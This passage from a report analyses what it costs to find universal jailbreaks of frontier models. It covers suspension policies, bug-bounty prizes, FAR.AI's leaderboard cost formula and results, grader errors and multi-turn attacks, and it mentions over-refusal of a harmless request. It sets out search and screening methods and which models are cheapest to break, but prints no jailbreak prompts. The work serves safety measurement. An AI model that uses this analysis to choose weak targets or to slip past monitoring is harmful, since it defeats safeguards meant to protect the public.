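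An attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak only once, so a suspension that comes a week later may hinder its use more than the search for it. Anthropic expects someone without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to develop a CBRN weapon, which gives the AI developer a second chance to notice. OpenAI sometimes acts without waiting, blocking an individual's identifier completely when it is highly confident of a violation.

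According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, customers can temporarily lose access to the company's most capable cyber models once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. OpenAI may suspend an individual user after human review and warnings, or the whole organisation if it has not supplied identifiers. Customers can appeal before the seven-day suspension ends.

OpenAI has been less consistent about whether to apply its extra checks to whole accounts or individual requests. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written for the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, said the company planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. Yet a help page from June 2026 said many risky requests could lead OpenAI to run extra checks on everything an account sent to two of its models. By 31 July, the page, now called *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer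 mentioned this.

OpenAI may have dropped the practice or only stopped describing it. Which one it did matters for automated search, because a check applied to each request separately responds to the ten-thousandth blocked request the same way as the first. Request-level checks are better for legitimate users, because a mistaken flag doesn't affect their next conversation, but they provide less of the kind of protection UK AISI recommends.

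Anthropic has published less about procedure. In describing its safeguards, it says that it investigates patterns of violations and may act against accounts. According to its 2025 safeguards report, stronger classifiers also examine conversations offline, where they can use more time and computing power than classifiers that run during a live answer. They look for jailbreaks in use and could help Anthropic estimate how often people discover new ones. Outside firms also monitor public forums and black markets on Anthropic's behalf. In mid-2026, Anthropic listed access controls and offline monitoring among the safeguards on Fable 5 but did not say what would trigger a suspension.

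Neither company's published accounts give the number of blocks that leads to a suspension, the period over which blocks are counted, or the share of attackers caught. The companies have a good reason to keep the limit secret, since attackers could use it to avoid suspension. But without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the search that cost UK AISI $330 would cost a criminal about the same or a hundred times more, or whether the companies would detect such a search before it succeeded.

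Monitoring can fail if traffic never reaches it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, intended only for internal use, that turned off blocking and the recording of flagged conversations for about 50,000 contractors. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, many without screening that could stop even a less capable attacker. Any of the contractors could have bypassed the classifiers at no cost, and Anthropic would have had to search the raw transcripts to discover it.

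## Rewards offered for universal jailbreaks, 2024–2026

Anthropic's top prize for a universal jailbreak rose from $15,000 in August 2024 to $35,000 in March 2026, and OpenAI's rose from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026. These prizes are poor evidence of how much it costs to find a jailbreak, or of whether that cost has risen as safeguards improved, because the developer chooses the amount and usually reveals little about the effort people put into winning it.

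### What the developers offered

Anthropic runs its programmes through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. After the public week of February 2025, Anthropic invited researchers to attack updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, offering up to $25,000 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). That programme closed on 18 May, and four days later its participants moved to a new one on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes an ongoing programme that pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak of the classifiers on the company's latest model.

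OpenAI has focused its rewards on biology. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer ten questions in a new chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept both prizes. The following spring, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and turned the contest into a continuing private programme.

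The last row of the table describes a contest for a different kind of attack. A blank cell means the organiser's announcement doesn't give that detail.

| Organiser and date | Target | Domain | Top prize | Questions | Who could enter | Publication of findings | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CBRN | $15,000 | 10 | Invited applicants | | No universal jailbreak |
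| Anthropic, February 2025 | Demonstration classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chemical weapons | $20,000 | 8 | Anyone | | One universal jailbreak, one borderline |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | CBRN | $25,000 | | Invited applicants | | |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | $25,000 | 10 | Vetted applicants | Confidentiality agreement | |
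| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5 | Biology and chemistry | $25,000 | 10 | Vetted applicants | Confidentiality agreement | |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Latest model and its classifiers | Biology | $35,000 | | Accepted applicants | Only with Anthropic's consent | |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Biology | $25,000, later $50,000 | 5 | Vetted applicants | Confidentiality agreement | |
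| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Biology | $50,000 | | Accepted applicants | Confidentiality agreement | |
| Gray Swan, October 2026 | AI agents | Hidden instructions | $300,000 in total | | Public contest | | |

The conditions for OpenAI's $25,000 reward changed between models. The GPT-5.5 list had five questions instead of ten, which should have made the task easier. If a prompt has an independent 90% chance of answering each question, it will answer all five 59% of the time and all ten 35% of the time. But from GPT-5 onwards the prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation, which the terms for ChatGPT agent did not require. The GPT-5.5 test also covered only Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application, and no longer offered a fixed prize for jailbreaks that used several prompts.

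Anthropic has also asked for cyber jailbreaks. When it restored Fable 5, it opened a HackerOne programme for reports about that model but did not specify a reward in its announcement.

Gray Swan's contests involve larger sums. By August 2025, it had awarded over $300,000 in prizes across all of them. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents in a contest that Gray Swan organised with UK AISI, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. More than 62,000 attacks, about one in 29, got an agent to break a policy, for example by disclosing private data.

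In October 2026, Gray Swan offered $300,000 in a single contest sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Contestants try to hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it will come across during a task, such as a web page. The $300,000 is the total prize money for the contest, and it rewards attacks that turn an agent against its own user rather than universal jailbreaks.

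### What a reward can reveal

A researcher who cares only about money should enter if

p × R > h × w

where p is the chance of winning, R is the prize, h is the number of hours the attempt will take and w is the value of an hour. With a 10% chance at $25,000, the expected prize is $2,500. Someone whose time is worth $100 an hour should spend no more than 25 hours on it.

The chance of winning also depends on how long the person works. If success is equally likely in every hour and the mean time to discovery is m hours, each hour carries about a 1/m chance of winning and is worth R/m. For a lone entrant, the work pays if

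R / m > w, or m < R / w

At $100 an hour, a $25,000 prize covers 250 hours of work, and doubling the prize covers 500. If capable people know about a prize and could enter but choose not to, they presumably expect a universal jailbreak to take more hours than the prize covers. Even then, their choice shows only what they believe about the cost, and they may be wrong.

Red-teamers often work for much less than this calculation would require. The $15,000 top prize in Anthropic's private 2024 trial was worth less than $10 an hour, given the trial's lower bound of about 1,570 hours. Even with awards for partial success, participants averaged about $20 an hour, which is low pay for a security specialist.

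Some people jailbreak models for pleasure. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard who earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 Gray Swan challenges in almost a year, or less than $10 per challenge. He started because he found it funny to watch the models fail. Enthusiasts like him may attack a system for a reward too small to attract a paid consultant.

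Fewer people may be able and willing to test leading models in future. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of such testers had shrunk as the work became more technical. The top performer on the company's original platform was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots, but attacks on agents take much more setup. A developer may therefore have to raise its prize to attract the same number of hours of testing, even if its safeguards are no stronger.

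### When nobody claims the prize

An unclaimed prize, whatever its size, is evidence of a long discovery time only if people tried hard to win it. Suppose the mean time to discovery is 100 hours and ten entrants each try for five hours. The prize then has a 61% chance of going unclaimed, although the system is fairly easy to break. By the rule of three, 50 hours of failed attempts give a lower bound on the mean of only about 17 hours. If 200 people had each failed after ten hours, the lower bound would be about 670 hours.

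Vetting applicants reduces the total hours spent searching for jailbreaks. Fewer than half of the people Anthropic invited to its 2024 trial were active. For the GPT-5 bounty, OpenAI asked applicants for their affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan, but did not state in its announcement how many people it would accept. Selecting skilled applicants makes each hour of failed attempts more informative and keeps dangerous questions away from the public, but it also excludes capable hobbyists who have no affiliation or prefer to stay anonymous.

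Confidentiality terms also deter some potential participants. Anthropic lets participants reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need its consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. OpenAI's confidentiality agreements for its first three biology bounties cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. For an academic who needs publications or a consultant who wants to advertise a success, the right to disclose the work may be worth more than a 10% chance at $25,000.

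Developers have a good reason for secrecy, since anyone can copy a published jailbreak. On a draft severity scale from Anthropic, a technique gets the lowest score for discoverability if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The same secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing whether a prize is unclaimed, because a winner bound by a confidentiality agreement may not be free to announce the win.

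Paying only the first finder makes entry less attractive as more people join. Suppose twenty equally able people each have a 10% chance of succeeding within 25 hours. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%, so each person has a 4.4% chance of being first. Each person's expected prize is then about $1,100, compared with $2,500 without competitors, which is enough to pay for 11 hours of work instead of 25. Under its 2026 terms, Anthropic reduces this problem by paying for every novel universal jailbreak, although someone who independently finds an earlier entrant's technique may still get nothing.

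Using a jailbreak may also be worth more to its finder than the reward. Axios noted in 2024 that bug bounties give hackers a reason to report flaws instead of exploiting them. That incentive is weak for someone who wants a jailbreak to misuse it. Such a person has no reason to apply, so the programme's results leave out whatever they spend or find.

In February 2026, five months after OpenAI opened its GPT-5 bounty, UK AISI reported that an automated search had beaten the model's input classifier with about $210 worth of queries. This was an easier task than OpenAI's challenge, which required one prompt to get all ten answers without triggering moderation. OpenAI announced the bounty before the testing, so its announcement gives no result. Even if the $25,000 prize went unclaimed, that would not show that the classifier was expensive to beat for someone who already had the right software.

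OpenAI's decision to double the GPT-5.5 reward is just as hard to interpret. The company raised it on 9 July 2026, with 18 days of testing left, and did not say whether anyone had won. Perhaps nobody had, and OpenAI thought a larger prize would attract more effort. Perhaps somebody had, and OpenAI was willing to pay more for the next discovery. Or it may have set the same reward for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to keep the programme simple. The first explanation would suggest a higher discovery cost than the second, and the third would not be evidence about cost.

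### When somebody is paid

A paid bounty shows that a jailbreak exists, but its amount is what the buyer agreed to pay, not what the jailbreak cost to find. Suppose one person finds a universal jailbreak in 20 hours and another takes 400. At $100 an hour, their time is worth $2,000 and $40,000, yet each collects $25,000. Once those hours are spent, each finder should accept any payment that beats the alternatives, such as publishing the jailbreak or keeping it, so the second may sell at a loss.

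*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI's general bug bounty now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, more than three times its top reward for a biology jailbreak. OpenAI may pay more because it expects those findings to do more damage or because it has to compete with other buyers, so the higher reward does not mean that they take three times as long to discover.

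OpenAI's $50,000 prize also can't be checked against the only dollar estimate for the same model family, because that estimate is a lower bound. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol above $14,200, based on a search that found none. The true cost could be well below OpenAI's prize or many times higher.

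Advertised maximums are a poor guide even to what developers pay. Anthropic uses a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, and reserves the right to decide which reports qualify. The company also wants people to report jailbreaks that are already public. Reporting one seen on a forum takes a few minutes, however long the jailbreak took to discover.

### Turning a bounty into a measurement

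The table lists eight offers for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic has published hours, participant numbers and outcomes for two of them, the private trial of 2024 and the public week of February 2025. The announcements for the other six include none of these figures. Cunningham and colleagues reported results from Anthropic's later bounty testing, but they grouped them by classifier design, so the results are hard to match to a particular prize.

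The most useful missing figure is the total hours worked, including by people who failed, ideally broken down by participant. A developer would also need to state the pass mark, the share of ordinary traffic the system refused, and the hours spent searching before each success.

Fredrikson told Kahn that in Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, participants jailbroke the weakest models within minutes, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took many hours, but usually no more than about a day. These times cannot be converted into hours of work because hundreds of people could move freely between the models.

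Ongoing programmes also need to report hours separately for each version of the system. Anthropic gives participants free access to a copy of its latest model with the classifiers then in use, so two people who enter a few months apart may attack different systems. In that case, adding their hours together would not give a valid lower bound for either system.

Developers could publish these figures without weakening their safeguards, because none of them would reveal a jailbreak or a test question. They could also learn more from the prize by raising it on a fixed schedule until somebody claimed it. Researchers who already had a working jailbreak would be tempted to wait for a larger reward, but they would risk losing it to a rival. The winning amount would show roughly what a developer must offer to obtain a universal jailbreak from that group. To estimate the cost of finding it, the developer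 would still have to ask the winner how long they had worked.

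## A dollar price for four models, July 2026

FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the AI Security Leaderboard, tried to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. For the leaderboard's first edition, launched on 29 July 2026, FAR.AI's researchers ran the same attacks against Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) and Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, also called xAI). They found universal jailbreaks of Grok at an average cost of $58 in model access, and of Gemini at $278. They found none for Fable 5 or Sol and put the cost for those two above $14,200.

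### How FAR.AI tested the models

Timm and colleagues collected 67 attack techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers tested a sample of 1,500 combinations, all of them static attacks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer composed the other 500, favouring techniques that had worked before.

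The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests. Half asked for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and the other half stated a harmful purpose openly. Outside specialists reviewed the technical half.

The researchers first sent every request ten times without any attack. Grok answered 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once, including seven of the 36 on radiological and nuclear subjects. Gemini and Sol each answered one, and Fable 5 answered none. No model answered any of the 180 requests that stated a harmful purpose.

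Running 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests against four models would have taken more than two million queries. FAR.AI reduced the number by testing in three rounds and dropping the attacks that did badly. An attack could advance in one domain and drop out in another.

| Round | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

An attack counted as a universal jailbreak for a model and domain if it succeeded on at least 54 requests, or 75%, in the last round. An attack that succeeded on all 36 technical requests still needed 18 successes on the openly harmful ones.

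The first round alone took 240,000 queries, but it probably eliminated few good attacks. If the grader made no mistakes, an attack with a true success rate of 75% would have had about a 3% chance of being eliminated.

### What the searches found

The table counts every attack that was universal in at least one domain. The average costs cover the random search only.

| Model | Random attacks that worked (of 1,000) | Expert attacks that worked (of 500) | Average cost per jailbreak |
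|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

On Grok, 77% of the red-teamer's attacks were universal in some domain, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Someone trying random combinations would need about 16 attempts on average to find a universal one on Grok and 56 on Gemini. With the red-teamer's list, they would need 1.3 and 2.2. The $58 and $278 are therefore what a search would cost someone with good software and no particular skill.

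The expert attacks are also the best evidence of a large gap between the models. By the rule of three, 500 failures mean that fewer than 0.6% of such attacks are likely to work on Fable 5 or Sol. Expert attacks are therefore at least 128 times as likely to work on Grok, and at least 77 times as likely to work on Gemini. The random attacks support much smaller ratios, of at least 21 for Grok and 6 for Gemini.

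FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates one result by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok in every domain tested. In the full report, $58 is the average cost of an attack that was universal in at least one domain, and neither search found a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

### The cost formula

For the headline averages, FAR.AI divided what it spent on the random search by the number of jailbreaks it found. The averages imply that it spent about $3,650 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and some of the 63 for Grok may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who tests one candidate at a time and stops at the first success. In simplified notation, their formula is

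cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R

The price per attempt, c, is the average cost of sending one request and receiving the answer. It depends on the developer's prices and the length of the exchange.

The square brackets contain the average number of attempts per candidate. The attacker screens each candidate on eight requests and keeps it if at least four succeed. A share s of candidates pass, and the attacker runs each of them on 95 more requests to confirm that it works across the domain.

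The attacker tries N/W candidates on average before succeeding, where N is the number of candidates in the pool and W is the number expected to pass both the screen and the confirmation. If 20 of 1,000 candidates would pass, the attacker tries 50 on average.

R corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the successful attacks have nothing distinctive in common, and it rises as they share more techniques.

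Suppose each attempt costs two cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen, one in 50 passes both tests, and R is 4. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per candidate on average, and the search costs $0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 4 = $70. Running every candidate on all 103 requests would raise the cost to $412.

### Why confirmation takes 103 requests

A candidate that succeeds on seven of eight requests may simply have been lucky. Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker wants no more than a 5% risk of accepting a jailbreak that really works on only 75% of requests. The attacker also wants an 80% chance of accepting one that works on 85%. The standard formula for the sample size is

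n = [(z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is 0.75 and p₁ is 0.85. The values z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. This gives

n = [(1.645 × 0.433 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.10]² ≈ 102.6

which rounds up to 103. The size of the sample depends mostly on the gap between the two success rates. An attacker who wanted to distinguish 75% from 80% would need 441 requests, and the cost of the search would rise roughly in proportion. A less careful attacker could accept a jailbreak after 20 or 30 requests and pay much less.

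### Whether near-duplicates should raise the price

To calculate R, the researchers compare each pair of successful attacks. They divide the number of distinctive techniques the two have in common by the number that appear in either. If n equally good attacks all overlap by the same fraction ρ, the correction simplifies to

R = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

R is 1 for ten unrelated attacks, 5.5 for ten that overlap by half, and 10 for ten identical ones. Timm and colleagues reason that a model with ten unrelated weaknesses is more exposed than one with ten versions of the same weakness.

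That is true of the model's overall security, since one patch might remove all ten versions. But similarity between jailbreaks doesn't affect how soon a random search first succeeds. If 20 of 1,000 candidates work, each random pick has a 2% chance of success, whether or not the 20 are alike. The correction therefore probably makes the estimated cost of the first jailbreak too high.

It would also help explain why FAR.AI has published two prices for a cyber jailbreak of Grok. The launch post gives $24, the average spent per jailbreak found, while the formula gives $206. Most of the difference must come from R and from a smaller adjustment that discounts attacks with middling success rates. The amount of testing cannot explain much of it, because FAR.AI's three rounds added up to 104 attempts for a successful attack and the formula uses 103.

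### Prices by domain

Timm and colleagues applied the formula to each model and domain, first for an attacker who screens candidates and then for one who runs every candidate on all 103 requests.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |
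| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

For Fable 5 and Sol, the figure is above $14,200 in every domain for both kinds of attacker.

Where the search succeeded, screening cut its cost by a factor of about five to eleven. The number of screening requests per candidate has a smaller effect. With one request per candidate, the median cost across the five domains is $129 for Grok and $323 for Gemini. With 30 requests, the medians are $323 and $979. Grok remains the cheapest model to jailbreak and Gemini the second cheapest at every setting the researchers tried.

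Random search failed on all four models in biology, unlike in the other domains. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said this was because developers started with biology, and it takes them about a year of testing and revision to make safeguards reasonably robust. When FAR.AI sent biology requests without an attack, Grok and Gemini also rejected most of them before the model had written anything. Gemini rejected almost none of the requests in the other four domains this way.

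### One bound for every model

When a search finds nothing, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. In that case, Timm and colleagues follow the rule of three and replace W with 3. After 1,000 failed candidates, the formula then implies that an attacker would need to try more than about 334 on average to find one that works.

The rest of the formula should then produce a different bound for each model, because developers charge different prices and some models write longer answers. The bound should also depend on the kind of attacker. If hardly any candidate passes the screen, the attacker who screens makes about eight attempts per candidate and the attacker who doesn't makes 103, so their bounds should differ by a factor of up to 13. But the report gives $14,200 in every case without explaining why.

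FAR.AI's spending on Grok suggests that this number is too high for at least one model. The $3,650 random search involved at least 40,000 requests, so the average request cost no more than about nine cents. At that price, testing 334 candidates would cost about $240 with screening and $3,100 without. The same calculation for Gemini gives about $330 and $4,300. These are rough limits. A large correction for near-duplicates could raise them, but it is unclear how FAR.AI would calculate one from a search with no successes.

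FAR.AI may have calculated one bound from its most expensive model, or from a deliberately high price, and used it everywhere. The bound hardly changes with the size of the screen, as if nearly every candidate had gone on to the full test. If $14,200 is the cost without screening, the bound for a more careful attacker could be as low as $1,100. That would still be higher than any of the screened prices for Grok and Gemini, so the ranking would not change, but the gap would be much less than a hundredfold.

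The bound is on the average cost, so some attackers would spend less, but the report also describes it as the least that an attacker will have to spend, with 95% confidence.

### Tools, labour and accounts

The prices exclude the attacker's time and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. According to the launch post, anyone could find the building blocks of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes of searching. Writing a program that combines and grades them takes longer.

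This omission affects the ratio between models as well as the total. Suppose a comparable program takes 80 hours to write, at $50 an hour. The first jailbreak of Grok then costs $4,058 instead of $58, and the bound for Fable 5 rises from $14,200 to $18,200. The gap falls from 245-fold to less than fivefold. The larger gap applies only to people who already have the tools, although one person could write the program and share it.

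The formula also leaves out suspended accounts. Gleave thinks bans do little now, because resellers make it easy to get another account. He suggests developers could require a deposit of, say, $500 before giving an account access to their latest model. Losing one deposit would cost an attacker more than eight times the average price of a Grok jailbreak.

The leaderboard also doesn't show how often each model refuses harmless requests, and a developer can make a model more robust by letting it refuse more of them. Fable 5 rejected all 360 harmful requests outright when FAR.AI sent them without an attack, but Gleave says it also switched to a weaker model when he asked how sake is fermented. Some of its advantage over Grok and Gemini may come from blocking legitimate requests more often.

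### What the grader missed

FAR.AI's automated grader missed 23.6% of real successes. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak had to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

The problem is worst in biology, where the grader missed 20 of 60 real successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score 67% on average and would usually fail. Because the sample is small, the true share of missed successes could be anywhere from 23% to 46%. Passing was still possible, since ten of the expert attacks were universal in biology on the older Grok 4.3. But the failure to find biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence than the failures in other domains.

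FAR.AI argues that these errors do not affect the ranking, because the grader missed similar shares for Gemini (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). It could not make the same comparison for the most robust models, because its reviewers found no real successes in 100 responses from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. By the rule of three, fewer than about 1.5% of such responses are likely to be successes, so the grader probably did not miss many.

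### How adaptive attacks change the ranking

Adaptive attacks could change the prices much more than grading errors could. UK AISI's automated search beat earlier Anthropic and OpenAI classifiers with a few hundred dollars' worth of queries. FAR.AI's bound for static attacks on the two companies' newer models is far higher. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost.

Cisco, a networking company, tested 15 closed models with both single prompts and conversations in which the attacker could adapt. It sent about 30,000 single prompts and held more than 1,400 conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversations. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports increases from 2.2% to 11.2% for Claude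 Opus 4.5 and from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4.

Some models ranked differently in conversations than against single prompts. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models in conversations, at about 8%. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its attack success rate in conversations by 45 percentage points, from a high of 88%.

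Cisco measured how often attacks succeeded and did not look for universal jailbreaks, and it tested older models than FAR.AI did. Still, the Claude and GPT models resisted attacks much better than Gemini 3 Pro in both tests, which suggests that FAR.AI's broad ordering might hold against adaptive attackers. The size of the gap is less certain, because the success rate against Gemini was more than six times that against GPT-5.4 with single prompts but only three times as high in conversations.

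### What "none found" means for Fable 5 and Sol

Experts can break a model that withstands every attack in FAR.AI's static search. FAR.AI also tried its 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and found no universal jailbreak. UK AISI's experts had previously found one for cyber requests in six hours. OpenAI updated its safeguards after that finding, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger system.

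Gleave says that in FAR.AI's experience, finding a universal jailbreak of the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models takes on the order of weeks, which he considers feasible for a persistent, well-resourced expert. Three weeks of full-time work at $100 an hour would cost $12,000, which is close to the $14,200 bound, but the two figures are unrelated. The expert's jailbreak may be short-lived, because a developer that spots it can cheaply retrain its external classifiers without retraining the main model.

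On 24 July 2026, five days before the leaderboard appeared, the prominent jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken all the major models. The claim remains unconfirmed, and FAR.AI's report and launch post do not mention it. When the podcast's host brought up Pliny's universal jailbreaks, Gleave answered from his own team's experience and did not confirm any of them.

Even if the claim is true, it does not contradict FAR.AI's result, because a skilled person working by hand is not limited to 1,500 static attacks. It is also unclear what "broken" means. In ordinary speech, one forbidden answer from each model would be enough, but FAR.AI required 54 successes out of 72 in a domain. Estimating a cost from the claim would also require knowing how many hours Pliny spent.

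Official testers have confirmed less than Pliny claims. UK AISI's June tests of Fable 5 had produced only a partial jailbreak. For Sol, МирТесен's Russian-language item *Британский институт безопасности выявил серьёзные уязвимости в модели OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks that got the model to find and exploit weaknesses in other people's software without human help. This second-hand account does not give the hours spent. If it is accurate, Sol can be broken at a finite cost, and FAR.AI's search was the wrong kind to find these jailbreaks.

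### Why the cheapest capable model sets the price

An attacker who can use any model has no reason to spend $14,200 on Fable 5 if Grok will do the job for $102. Let Dᵢ be the cost of finding a universal jailbreak of model i. The price this attacker faces is

price = the lowest Dᵢ among models capable enough for the task

By FAR.AI's figures, Grok sets this price in every domain except biology, at $102 to $206. Making Fable 5 ten times harder to jailbreak would not change it. If SpaceXAI brought Grok up to Fable 5's level, attackers would move to Gemini, and the price would rise only to between $307 and $581, about two to three times as much. The price would reach the level of the strongest two models only if Google made the same improvement to Gemini.

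The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which model is weakest. Suppose someone who wants a chemical jailbreak gives each model a $300 trial and starts with Fable 5 and Sol. They waste $600, then have about a 95% chance of success with Grok, at an average cost of around $100. An attacker can now avoid even that wasted $600 by checking the leaderboard, although FAR.AI sent its findings to the developers before publishing them.

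According to the launch post, an attacker who tries several models may give up, or attract enough attention to get caught, before finding a weak one. But each developer sees only the attempts on its own systems, so an attacker who divides the work among several companies looks less suspicious to each of them.

The price may be even lower for open-weight models, which UK AISI found much quicker to jailbreak than closed ones. Gleave says that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak one. An attacker who has downloaded the model also has no account to lose. FAR.AI left open-weight models out of the first leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them.

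The price of a useful jailbreak depends on which models can do the attacker's task. If only Fable 5 can complete a particular cyberattack, the cheap jailbreaks of Grok are irrelevant to that attack, and Fable 5's safeguards determine the cost. FAR.AI did not test whether the answers it obtained were accurate or how much they would help an attacker, so its prices don't show which tasks the weaker models could handle. Similarly, on a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a cyber jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if existing models or tools already offer the same help, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. As weaker models improve, they will be able to do more tasks, and the price of help with those tasks will fall to the cost of jailbreaking the weaker models.

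### Newer models and later tests

FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release and to add a section on open-weight models. All four developers have since released newer models, which the July prices don't cover. Even during testing, the prices depended on the model version. Grok 4.5 replaced Grok 4.3 between the two weeks of testing, and the expert attacks that had been universal in biology on Grok 4.3 were not universal on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as easy to jailbreak as Grok 4.3 or easier.

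A separate index from the security company F5, which scores models on resistance to attack, points to a similar decline followed by a recovery. F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* reports that in August Grok 4.5 had the lowest score on the leaderboard, 45.20, compared with 70.28 for Grok 4.3. In F5 Labs' later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 is third with 93.31. If FAR.AI's attacks also work less often on Grok 4.7, Grok may no longer be the cheapest of the closed models to jailbreak. F5 uses different attacks and does not estimate cost, so its scores can't be converted into a new price.

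Gray Swan has since launched a tracker that covers newer models from all four companies, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7. It measures many kinds of hazard, from cheating on tests to hidden instructions in web pages, but the published results don't give the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, which FAR.AI's fixed attacks were not designed to measure.

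## What a discovered jailbreak is worth to an attacker

An attacker who spends $58 or seven hours finding a universal jailbreak has so far bought only access. What that access is worth depends on how good the answers are, how much of the attacker's task they cover and how long the method keeps working. If finding the jailbreak costs D and each use costs u, the net gain from r requests is roughly

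gain ≈ r × q × v − (D + u × r)

Here q is the share of the jailbroken model's answers that are as good as an unrestricted model's, and v is how much more a good answer is worth to the attacker than the best help available elsewhere. If either is zero, the jailbreak is worth nothing to the attacker, even if it cost nothing to find.

### How good the answers are

Checking whether a bomb recipe would work takes expertise, and few outsiders have an unrestricted version of the model for comparison. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 school maths problems and some harder competition problems. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models of three sizes to refuse these subjects. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems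 to mention bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's existing safety training made it refuse them. They then applied eight jailbreaks and marked the answers.

They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without restrictions − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without restrictions

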